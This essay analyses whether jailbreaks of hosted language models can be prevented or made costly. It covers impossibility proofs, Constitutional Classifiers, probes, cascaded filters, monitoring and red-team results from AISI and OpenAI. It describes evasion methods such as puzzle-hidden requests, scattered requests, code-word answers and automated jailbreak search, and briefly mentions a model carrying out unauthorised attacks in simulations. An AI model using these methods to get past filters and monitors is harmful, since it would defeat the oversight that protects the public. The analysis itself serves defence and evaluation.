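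The argument relies on a time-lock puzzle, which is a message that someone can seal quickly but nobody else can open without a set amount of computing. In one well-known design, opening it requires squaring a number repeatedly. Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so extra computers don't help. The person who made the puzzle knows a secret that allows a shortcut.

The attacker encodes a harmful request in such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the wording of an ordinary-looking prompt. A harmless question can be phrased in many ways, and the attacker uses the puzzle to choose among them. A model that runs for long enough can recover the puzzle from the wording, solve it and follow the request. A much faster filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle and can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

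The proof has four premises:

1. The filter runs significantly faster than the model.
2. Harmless prompts are varied enough to hide a puzzle in.
3. Time-lock puzzles are as slow to open as cryptographers believe.
4. The model recovers puzzles from prompts and obeys what it finds inside.

The first three are reasonable. The fourth describes a model that the researchers invented for the proof, and they admit that its behavior may be contrived. They prove that some model exists that no fast filter can protect, which doesn't mean that the models in use today can't be protected.

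Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses tend to become real. They cite a flaw in programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity until 2016, when a thief used it to steal more than $60 million. That is a good reason to take the proof seriously as a warning, but we can't infer from it how likely a model like theirs is to appear.

They also prove that a filter that checks the model's answer can fail, even if it runs for longer than the model, when harm is hard to recognise from the text. One of their examples is a business plan that would cut costs by quietly excluding certain kinds of customer. The result matters less for a recipe for a nerve agent, which an expert can recognise on sight. They accept that filters are easy to build where harm is easy to spot.

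A developer could respond by making the filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that the developer would then have to make the filter itself safe, and that a developer who knew how to do that could have used the same method on the model. The filter's much narrower job weakens this objection. It only has to allow or block text, not help the user, so it avoids the conflict between helpfulness and refusal. The proofs also don't rule out a filter that can inspect the kind of internal model activity that *Any-Depth Alignment* measured.

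### Why a proof that a bypass exists doesn't settle the matter

All three arguments are about the absence standard, which requires that no jailbreak exist at all. They give good reasons to think that a general-purpose model can't meet it. But a model's defenses can still be useful if jailbreaks take long enough to find, just as a combination lock is useful even though some combination opens it.

None of the proofs measures how hard it is to find a prompt that works. Wolf's theorem comes closest, because it gives the length of such a prompt. But even a short prompt can be hard to find, since there are far more possible 14-sentence prompts than anyone could try. The theorem's method is to copy the style of the model's bad part, which helps an attacker only if he can get something that resembles that part.

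Nobody has proved that iOS is free of flaws, and Calif found several in 2026. Rice's theorem applies to programs in general, so it also rules out a perfect automatic check for malicious apps. Easy jailbreaks of current iPhones ended anyway, so arguments of this kind aren't enough to show that easy jailbreaks of language models must continue. Someone who thinks language models will turn out differently needs to point to something about them that phones don't share.

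One such difference is what each system has to check. Before an iPhone runs an app, it checks for a valid signature. This check can be exact because the signature either matches or doesn't, and the phone doesn't have to work out what the app is for. A language model has to judge the meaning of a request and the likely use of the answer, and even experts can disagree about those.

Glukhov and colleagues consider giving a chatbot an exact lock like the iPhone's, where the developer approves a fixed list of requests and answers and blocks everything else. That would be secure, but the chatbot would become little more than a large lookup table. Apple could lock the iPhone without making it much less useful to most owners, because they only wanted to run approved apps, whereas people use a chatbot because it can answer questions that nobody has approved in advance.

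### Repairing code and retraining a model

The other difference is how developers fix flaws. Suppose a program writes a customer's name into a space that holds 20 letters and never checks the length. An attacker can enter a longer name and overwrite whatever comes next in memory. An engineer adds a line that rejects names longer than 20 letters, and after that no name can cause the same error there. The engineer can read the new line and see why it works, and the rest of the program stays the same.

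A developer that learns of a jailbreak has no such line to correct. It collects examples of the attack, labels them as requests to block, and trains the model or its filter on them. Training makes small changes to a very large number of parameters, which moves the boundary between what the system allows and blocks. The system then usually blocks the examples and similar requests, but nobody can read the parameters to see exactly where the boundary now lies. The system may also block some harmless requests.

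One such repair was the new filter for Fable 5. Anthropic said in June 2026 that in over 99% of cases the filter stopped the technique Amazon's researchers had reported. The filter also blocked more harmless requests than before. A correct patch for the name error would have stopped every attack that relied on that error, without inconveniencing anyone.

The missing fraction of a percent could matter to someone who keeps trying. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts would give about a 63% chance of at least one success. The risk with this technique seems small, because Anthropic says the answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, and repeated attempts would also show up in its monitoring.

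This supports Anthropic's remark that software flaws are easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. The company has an interest in lowering expectations of its own product, but the remark fits what happened in 2023, when retraining Claude v1.3 blocked role-play jailbreaks and left other kinds working.

Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, disagrees with part of this. Google doesn't accept jailbreaks in its programme for reporting security flaws, and says that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". In an article for AI Frontiers, Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, of the research programme MATS, reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks with a few examples. They are campaigning for developers to accept reports of jailbreaks, and their case is stronger if jailbreaks can be fixed quickly.

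Some experimental evidence supports their claim. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested ways of reacting to new jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples of each. The most successful method was to have an AI system write many variations on the examples, then train a filter on all of them. The filter blocked far more attacks of the kinds it was trained on, and more of some other kinds, while refusals of harmless requests rose only modestly. But the test used a fixed collection of attacks, and real attackers would change their methods once the filter started to block them.

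Retraining a filter can be better than patching software because the retrained filter may block attacks that nobody has reported yet. Fixing the check on a form's name field does not fix the same mistake in the address field. The developer can also install the retrained filter on its own servers for every user at once, while Apple has to wait for owners to update their phones.

Gleave and Barton-Cooper's optimism seems justified for jailbreaks that someone has already found and reported. But Anthropic's remark covers finding jailbreaks as well as fixing them, and a quick repair doesn't stop a class of attack that the developer hasn't heard of. Gleave and Barton-Cooper's article mentions research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. So the developers of those two models had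 either not made the quick repairs or made repairs that didn't cover the combinations.

Each repair to a filter can also block more harmless requests, a side effect that repairs to code usually don't have. Apple can fix 163 flaws in one update without taking anything away from an ordinary user. If a model receives 10 million requests and each repair wrongly blocks another 0.05% of them, 20 repairs would block about 100,000 more harmless requests. A developer can reduce these errors, as Anthropic did with its biology filter, but that takes further work and risks letting some attacks through again.

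## The view that layered defences can make jailbreaks too costly

Testing laboratories rate safes by how many minutes they would hold out against a burglar with good tools. Any safe can eventually be broken into, but it only has to last until someone responds to the alarm. A developer can protect a language model in a similar way, by making jailbreaks slow to find and watching for people who are trying to find them.

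Anthropic took this approach with Fable 5. It aimed to make any jailbreaks narrow or very expensive, and used monitoring to shut down attacks that succeeded. It wrote in June 2026 that testers, including outside institutes, had spent thousands of hours on the model without finding a universal jailbreak. Because this view judges defences by how costly they make jailbreaks, one successful jailbreak doesn't refute it. A critic would have to show that attackers can get serious help cheaply and keep getting it.

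### Why a narrow jailbreak may yield little

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, concentrate on universal jailbreaks because their main worry is that a model could help a beginner make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A beginner would need detailed answers at nearly every step, and those answers would have to be right, because a beginner can't spot mistakes.

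They illustrate this with a simple model. Their most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six questions out of ten, so they assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. If the attacker needs one every time and the steps are independent, the chance of getting through *n* steps is 0.6ⁿ:

- 5 steps: about 8%
- 10 steps: about 0.6%
- 20 steps: about 0.004%

Sharma and colleagues call their model an illustration, and it leaves out options that real attackers have, such as looking up a missing step in a textbook or trying a different jailbreak. The argument is also weaker for cyberattacks, because someone who asks for an exploit can run it and see whether it works.

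Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. It normally got 74% right. When the researchers used two jailbreaks that broke up the request and disguised the answer, it got 32% with one and 49% with the other. Guessing would score about 25%. The difference between the two jailbreaks is bad for defenders, because attackers can look for techniques that do less damage.

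Several safeguards together can be much stronger than any one of them if they fail on different requests. Suppose two filters each miss 5% of attacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, an attack gets past both 0.25% of the time, or once in 400 attempts. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the second filter stops nothing that the first one missed.

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Constitutional Classifiers are Anthropic's best documented attempt to build such filters. A developer could make one for the supermarket's cooking assistant as follows:

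1. The developer writes a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that describes what to allow and what to block. The supermarket's rules might allow quiche and block custard tart. It matters to list permitted subjects as well, because otherwise the filter would learn to block anything that mentions pastry.
2. A language model without refusal training writes thousands of requests and answers that fit each rule. Each example comes with a label, since the developer knows which rule produced it.
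3. Software rewrites the examples in other languages, in different words and in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model invents new attacks. The developer also adds a large collection of harmless requests to reduce false positives.
4. The developer trains two smaller language models on all this, one to judge requests and one to judge answers.

Users see each word as the model writes it, so the output filter has to check the answer before it is complete. After every token, it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the banned answer were a recipe, "Preheat the oven" would score low, but the score would rise as the recipe went on to sugar, cream and egg yolks. The answer would stop once the score passed a set threshold.

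Sharma and colleagues also trained the request filter to block attempts to agree on a code with the model. This addresses part of the problem that Glukhov and colleagues raised about encoded answers.

If a new danger appears, the developer can add a rule, generate examples and retrain the filters without waiting for attackers to supply enough real examples.

### What the January 2025 paper found

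The paper's best-known figures come from two systems. The first was a prototype that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it through HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, and about 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions.

The researchers estimated that testers spent more than 3,000 hours on the prototype. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it got answers to all ten questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. None of the jailbreaks in the 113 reports that testers submitted met this standard. One seemed to, but a software error had let through up to 128 more tokens after the filter flagged the answer.

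However, the prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. A filter that blocked everything would withstand any number of hours of attack, so the result shows only that strong resistance is possible with a refusal rate no customer would accept.

Sharma and colleagues compared the layers on a sample of the testers' prompts. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, a low figure because many testers had reworded their questions until they were nearly harmless. Refusal training reduced the rate only to 14%. Adding the request filter brought it down to 2%, and adding the answer filter as well brought it to 0.5%.

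The second system, meant for everyday use, had smaller filters, a longer list of permitted subjects and rules about chemical weapons only. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post that announced the paper, reports a test with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts. The success rate was 86% without the filters and 4.4% with them.

This protection had far smaller drawbacks than the prototype's. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Computing costs rose by 23.7%. But the paper tested this version only with automated attacks prepared in advance. People are a harder test because they can see what fails and try something else.

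### The public challenge

Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025 and set eight questions about chemical weapons. According to the post, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model.

Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did over the next two. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak and that another entrant's was borderline. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

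The winning team spent at most a week on its universal jailbreak. All the participants together spent 3,700 hours, which would come to $185,000 at $50 an hour, but that total includes hundreds of people who failed. It is a poor estimate of what an attacker would pay, because an attacker with money would try to hire someone like the winners.

Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas on a live service it could have investigated people who kept setting them off and retrained the filters. Both points are fair, but a real attacker would have had more than a week.

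### Judging the request and the answer together

After further testing, Cunningham and colleagues found two weaknesses in the 2025 design. Attackers could get a request past the request filter by scattering pieces of it through a long, harmless-looking text. They could also have the model disguise its answer. If a customer had the cooking assistant call custard "sunshine", an answer about pouring sunshine into a pastry case would look odd but harmless to a filter that checked only the answer.

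The researchers replaced the two filters with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the answer alongside the request as the model writes. It was harder to fool, but it took about 50% more computing power to run than the old pair because a larger model now had to check every answer.

### Paying for the expensive filter only when necessary

To reduce the cost, they put a cheaper filter in front of the expensive one. The cheap filter checks everything and passes on only what looks suspicious. If *c*₁ is the cost of checking a request with the cheap filter, *c*₂ the cost with the expensive one and *p* the share of traffic passed on, the average cost per request is:

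*c*₁ + *p* × *c*₂

In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built, the cheap filter cost about a third as much as the expensive one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If *c*₂ is 1, the average cost is:

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

This is less than half the cost of using the expensive filter on everything. The cheap filter can also wrongly flag many requests without annoying anyone, because it never refuses a request itself. But it must catch most attacks, because anything it lets through never reaches the better filter. The researchers therefore set it to flag the vast majority of the attacks they had collected.

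The lightweight filter now accounted for about 77% of the total compute (0.33 out of 0.43), so it was the obvious place to save more.

### Reading the model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, it calculates thousands of numbers for each token, uses them to choose the next one and normally discards them. Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe, a very simple filter that uses these numbers instead of the text. The probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

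score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*

Here the *a*s are the model's internal numbers, the *w*s are the weights and *b* is a constant. A high score means the exchange is probably harmful. To stop a single odd word from setting off the probe, the researchers averaged the scores of neighbouring tokens. They also adjusted the training for answers that start harmlessly and turn dangerous later, so that the probe wouldn't flag the harmless opening.

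The probe adds very little computation because it reuses what the model has already computed. For one open-weight model, the researchers calculated that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate filter would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

With the probe as the first stage, *c*₁ is close to zero. It passed on about 5.5% of traffic, so the average cost is about:

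0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055

This is about an eighth of 0.43, which matches the reduction the researchers reported. The final system judges suspicious traffic by combining the scores of the probe and the compute-heavy filter, weighted nearly equally.

Probes also weaken Ball and colleagues' argument about filters that run faster than the model they guard. A probe doesn't have to interpret the request itself, because it uses the model's own calculations. But those calculations may not contain signs of harm, and a simple sum may not detect the signs that are there.

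### What the 2026 tests found

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, and each of those answers was at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Attempts by testers | High-risk jailbreaks found | Share of normal requests refused |
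|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt for the comparison | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then expensive filter | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and filter combined | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to jailbreak the final design, which protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found one high-risk jailbreak, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak.

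The extra computing required has clearly fallen, and Anthropic puts it at about 1% for the final system when it protects Claude Opus 4. The evidence that this system resists jailbreaks better than the 2025 design is weaker, because the counts are small. Testers found one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, compared with about four expected at the old design's rate. Even if nothing had improved, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs combined, which had eight high-risk jailbreaks in almost a million attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the old one. But Anthropic also changed the questions and the rewards between rounds, so the comparison isn't exact.

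How much the refusal rate improved depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the final rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop, relative to the 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals measured in 2025. Relative to the rebuilt 2025 design, the drop is about a third, and two of the other designs refused fewer queries. Anthropic also calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, which would include any that should have been refused.

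Still, 0.05% is low, a tenth of the false-positive rate in the earlier worked example. But these filters had an easier job than Fable 5's cyber filter, because people ordinarily have little reason to ask about nerve agents, while programmers constantly ask about bugs. The low rate for weapons is therefore weak evidence that a cyber filter could do as well.

The time testers needed is less encouraging for the view that defences can make jailbreaks too costly. Testers found four universal jailbreaks of the rebuilt 2025 design and reported an average of 27 hours' work. They found one for the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. That much work would deter a casual attacker, but a criminal group could easily pay for it. Filters alone had therefore not made universal jailbreaks very expensive for skilled attackers, so it matters whether the developer can catch attackers during those hours.

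### What a hosted service has that a phone maker lacks

Someone looking for a flaw in iOS can buy an iPhone, disconnect it from the internet and test thousands of attacks without Apple knowing. They can also take the software apart to see how the defences work. With a hosted model, the filters stay on the developer's servers and every failed attempt passes through them.

In the earlier example, 100 attempts with a 1% chance each gave an attacker about a 63% chance of success. If the developer closes the account after ten blocked attempts, the chance falls to about 10%. Using ten accounts brings it back to 63%, so the developer also has to detect when one person controls several accounts.

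The developer can also change its defences for all users at once, though training a new filter takes time. Anthropic had the improved filter for Fable 5 ready by 30 June 2026, 18 days after the government's order, and the model was offline throughout. If it had stayed online, attackers could have used the technique while Anthropic worked on the fix.

Apple can't stop someone from using a phone they already own, but the developer of a hosted model can close an attacker's account. The easier it is for the attacker to get another account, the less this helps. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some misuse involved stolen business logins. Closing such an account cuts off the customer whose login was stolen, while the attacker switches to another account.

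### Keeping records, and what it costs

A developer has to keep records of jailbreak attempts to connect those made on different days or from different accounts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as the reason for the 30-day retention rule introduced with Fable 5. Some attackers send hundreds of slight variations on a prompt, and each may look odd but harmless on its own. Spying campaigns like the one that used Claude Code in 2025 can be just as hard to recognise from a single request.

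Anthropic already kept the conversations of ordinary consumers. The new rule affected organisations with zero data retention agreements, which said that Anthropic would keep nothing. These customers often had the most sensitive information.

Customers quickly objected to the new terms. On 10 June 2026, the day after Fable 5's release, Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of the model while its lawyers reviewed the terms. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing their data would break privacy rules.

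Anthropic then worked out an alternative with more than 100 customers and announced it in September. The system, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets a customer keep the records in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search the records for signs of misuse and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate, so Anthropic's employees don't have to read the records. According to Willing, OpenAI had announced a comparable system the month before.

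The headline of Willing's article is overstated, because the requirement still exists. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists models up to Fable 5.2 of November 2026, still gives 30 days as the default retention period. Eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models with zero data retention until they move to the new system. Anthropic's filters still check their requests as they arrive.

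The new system should work well when a thief uses a company's stolen login, because the company wants to catch the thief. It would work less well if the customer were the attacker, such as a front company for a foreign intelligence service, because the warnings would go to the attacker. Preventing this would depend largely on how carefully Anthropic checks who is eligible. During the temporary exemption, Anthropic also has no stored records from those customers to search for a slow or scattered attack.

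### Automated search for jailbreaks

The main objection to this view is that adaptive automated search has beaten both published defences and deployed filters. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports that such a search beat Constitutional Classifiers and GPT-5's input filter.

If software can search for jailbreaks, the hours human testers spend are a poor guide to what a jailbreak costs. A program can run overnight without rest or pay, and computing tends to get cheaper. Anthropic's own experience supports the objection. Cunningham and colleagues mention that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks of the probe-free two-stage design, using automated tools and substantial effort. The programme's paid testers had found no universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's, so a clean result from human testers doesn't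 rule one out.

One of defenders' three replies is that probes are harder to fool than filters that read text. Anthropic argues that an attacker can manipulate what Claude writes much more easily than its internal activity. Its probe nearly matched a filter that needs much more compute on about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier human testing, and human testers then attacked the complete system. But stored attacks can't adapt to a new defence, and Cunningham and colleagues report no automated search aimed at the probe, so it is still unclear whether the probe would withstand one.

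Another reply is to combine different kinds of filter, so that an attack that gets past one is less likely to get past the rest. On the stored exchanges, the probe and the separate filter agreed less than two separate filters did, and combining them stopped more attacks than either did alone. The researchers chose the best mix using the same data they used to measure the result, so the result is slightly inflated, but an equal mix did almost as well. This is good evidence that the two make different mistakes on known attacks. The paper also doesn't test whether an automated search could find the rare prompt that gets past both.

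The remaining reply is that defenders can catch the search while it is running. A program that tries many variations leaves a record of its attempts, and the filters are likely to flag many of the failures. This can work even with imperfect filters, as long as they block enough attempts to draw attention before one succeeds. Anthropic designed its record-keeping partly for this purpose, but its explanation of the policy includes no figures for how many searches it catches or how quickly. Speed matters most, because an attacker who already has a universal jailbreak can use it from a new account that has never set off a filter.

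## Whether each generation of models costs more to break

If each generation of models takes more work to jailbreak than the last, models are following the iPhone's path. iOS 13.5 had a public jailbreak within a week in 2020, while iOS 26 went 326 days without one. People who trust layered defences should expect the effort to rise, while those who think the weakness is inherent should expect attackers to keep finding universal jailbreaks with about the same effort, however often developers patch the models.

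### Ten minutes, then seven hours

The clearest measurement so far comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose experts attack models in partnership with the companies that make them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak that would get answers about biological misuse took an expert ten minutes on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one, about 40 times as long. But AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

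However, the expert broke the earlier system using a flaw that was already public, so the ten minutes leave out the work of finding it, while the seven hours on the later system include inventing a new jailbreak. The comparison is still fair from an attacker's point of view, because an attacker will use whatever takes the least effort. But if someone published the new jailbreak, others could break the later system in minutes too, until the developer blocked it.

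Part of the gap may also reflect differences between companies, because AISI doesn't name the two systems or say that the same company made both. Xander Davies, whose team at AISI does this testing, gave more of its results in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). Some of the latest models at that time took the team about 30 minutes to jailbreak, and others took about five hours. The subject of the requests mattered even more. The team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests, a 30-fold difference that is nearly as large as the one between the two systems.

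AISI attributes these differences to how much work each developer has put into its defences and which subjects it chose to protect. A filter trained to recognise questions about viruses does not block questions about fraud. Developers can also block a subject more strictly if few people have a harmless reason to ask about it.

Using data from a public attack competition that it ran with Gray Swan, AISI found that differences in models' scores on GPQA, the science test, accounted for less than 10% of the differences in how well they resisted attack (R² = 0.097). According to Davies, people once thought that models would stop giving harmful answers when they became clever enough to understand the situation. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it can interpret a language or code that its filter can't.

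### The record from December 2025 to September 2026

Most later figures come from system cards, the documents developers publish about a model's abilities and safety tests. The table below draws on AISI's comparison, Anthropic's June statement about Fable 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card, *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip, here the equivalent of an Nvidia A100.

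| Published | System | Subject | Tester | Effort | Universal jailbreak found? | Who checked the repair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Unnamed | Biology | AISI | 10 minutes | Yes, from a known flaw | Not reported |
| December 2025 | Unnamed, released six months later | Biology | AISI | Over 7 hours | Yes | Not reported |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Cyber | AISI | 6 hours | Yes | AISI tried but couldn't |
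| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Not broken down | Several, including outside institutes | Thousands of hours | No | Does not apply |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Cyber | AISI | Often a matter of hours | Yes, in every round | OpenAI |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Cyber and biology | Four private organisations | Over a month | Number not given | OpenAI |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Cyber | OpenAI's automated search | Over 700,000 GPU-hours | Yes | OpenAI |
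| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Several, including cyber | Four private organisations | Not given | None that met OpenAI's criteria | Does not apply |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Cyber and biology | OpenAI's automated search | At least 200,000 GPU-hours | New jailbreaks, breadth not given | OpenAI, still testing |

The effort needed to jailbreak a model rises clearly only in biology, and only between two unnamed systems. In cybersecurity, AISI needed hours in both April and July. The figures most favourable to defenders come from tests that the developers organised and reported themselves.

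### AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including tasks the model carries out on its own over many steps. OpenAI then changed its safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI to check had a configuration error, so AISI couldn't tell whether the final safeguards stopped the attack. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, which draws on AISI's account, reports the same problem and adds that GPT-5.5 was already available to the public. OpenAI says the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other outside testing, but that testing didn't include AISI's jailbreak.

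For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity, much like Anthropic's probes. According to OpenAI, the cyber safeguards on Sol, the largest version, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. AISI then tested the system in rounds, and OpenAI improved it in response to the jailbreaks AISI reported. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round.

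This is the best evidence against the iPhone comparison, because AISI tested the repairs as well as the original defences, and found another jailbreak after each set of repairs. By launch, OpenAI had worked on blocking the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

These jailbreaks were also serious because they let the model work through long tasks, such as finding flaws and developing exploits, apparently without making it less skilled. In its analysis of the threat, OpenAI considers such jailbreaks the main ones to prevent, because a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and needing a new jailbreak for each would take a great deal of effort.

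GPT-5.6 may still have been harder to break than GPT-5.5. When AISI tested GPT-5.6, it could read the reasoning of the model that judges suspicious conversations, had the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, and could see immediately how the filters had labelled each attempt. Real attackers have none of this. OpenAI doesn't describe the access AISI had for GPT-5.5. If it was more limited, then the safeguards had improved by July, because AISI needed similar hours even with more access.

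### What 700,000 GPU-hours found

OpenAI also used software to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The search would have occupied 1,000 GPUs for about a month. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, it would have cost about $1.4 million.

OpenAI tested the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With the filters' blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks when jailbroken and 83.6% without the jailbreak. So the jailbreak barely reduced the model's abilities, unlike the two that Anthropic tried on Claude Opus 4. With blocking turned on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%, and after OpenAI added further protections, it solved none.

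The fall from 10% to zero shows that OpenAI could fix a flaw once it had found it. But the zero applies only to that attack, and AISI still expected new jailbreaks after this work. The initial 10% was also worse than it sounds, because an attacker trying to get into any of a hundred companies would be satisfied with ten.

### Whether GPT-6 Astra is harder to jailbreak

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is the first model it has placed at the top level of its scale for cyber ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker trying prompts from those tests at random would need about 12 tries on average to get past Astra and two or three to get past Sol. That is an improvement, but 12 tries might take only a few minutes, so refusal training still needs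 the filters around it.

This kind of comparison can also favor the newer model. In the system card, OpenAI describes a fixed set of attacks written by AI systems that it had instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. To check whether Astra could resist attacks unlike those in its training, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking system it hadn't used to train Astra. It also ran a harder test, in which the attacker reads the model's answers and adapts. If the attacker gets 20 attempts, the model passes only by resisting all 20. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, and OpenAI says these attackers were quite different from the ones it had trained against.

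The previous generation had made no such progress. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as the less capable GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's adaptive test for that generation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update, also found the new versions comparable to recent predecessors. Astra improved after OpenAI introduced new training against jailbreaks, which fits AISI's view that robustness comes from deliberate work rather than greater ability.

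Some measures of safety even get worse from one generation to the next. In OpenAI's tests of severe biology requests, the share of safe answers fell from 95.8% for GPT-5.5 to 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then rose to 99.8% for Astra. Apple can keep a defence in later phones once it has built it into its chips, but OpenAI has to train refusals into each model and trains separate classifiers to read each model's internal activity. It therefore has good reason to run old jailbreaks against every new model. When it did so with Astra, the old cyber jailbreaks produced no working exploits.

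Astra's stronger safeguards also block more legitimate work. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the protected model on biology requests. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. A model that is harder to jailbreak partly because it refuses more is less impressive than one that became harder to jailbreak and stayed as useful.

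The card's section on jailbreak testing includes no AISI result, which makes Astra difficult to compare with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. As of late November 2026, AISI's blog listed no post presented as a jailbreak test of Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 or Google's Gemini 4 Argon. One post covered unauthorised attacks that Astra carried out in simulations, but these concern the model's own behaviour rather than jailbreaks. Gray Swan's figure of 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon measures prompt injection, so it can't substitute for a jailbreak result.

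### Why the hours are hard to compare

Testers often attack different parts of the system. OpenAI's refusal figures for Astra come from the model alone, without the filters and monitoring that surround it in ChatGPT, while AISI attacks the whole system. A model that does badly when tested alone can therefore be well protected in use, and one that refuses nearly everything in a laboratory test can still be vulnerable in use if its filters miss a new kind of attack.

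The tests also make jailbreaking look easier than it is for real attackers. Developers share inside information with authorised testers, who don't risk losing their accounts, while an attacker might lose several before finding a jailbreak. But testers have a deadline, so attackers, who don't, may find jailbreaks that the testers missed.

The choice of requests can affect the result too. AISI tested its jailbreak of GPT-5.5 on requests supplied by OpenAI. A developer is well placed to know which requests are the most dangerous, but it also knows which ones its filters were trained to catch. An independent tester using its own secret requests would give better evidence that the protection extends beyond the developer's list.

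Skill may be the hardest thing to hold constant. Davies calls the time his team needs "a pretty rough metric", and says that whenever defenders made progress, his team developed more sophisticated attacks. The hours therefore depend on the attackers' skill as well as the model's defences. If AISI's experts had become twice as fast between two models and still needed six hours for each, the second would have taken them 12 hours at their earlier speed. Defences can therefore improve while the hours stay flat, but flat hours are still bad news for the developer, because attackers are improving as well.

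AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts did to develop a jailbreak like the seven-hour one. For novices, the time it takes for an expert's jailbreak to become public may matter more than the time needed to develop one.

### What "none found" means

A report that testers found no jailbreak tells us little unless we know how hard they looked. Suppose a tester has the same small chance of finding a universal jailbreak in every hour of work, and that finding one takes *M* hours on average. The chance of finding none in *T* hours is then:

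e^(−*T*/*M*)

If a jailbreak takes six hours on average, a team that stops after six hours has about a 37% chance of finding nothing. After 18 hours, the chance is about 5%. In general, a team has to search without success for about three times *M* to be 95% confident that the true average is longer than *M*.

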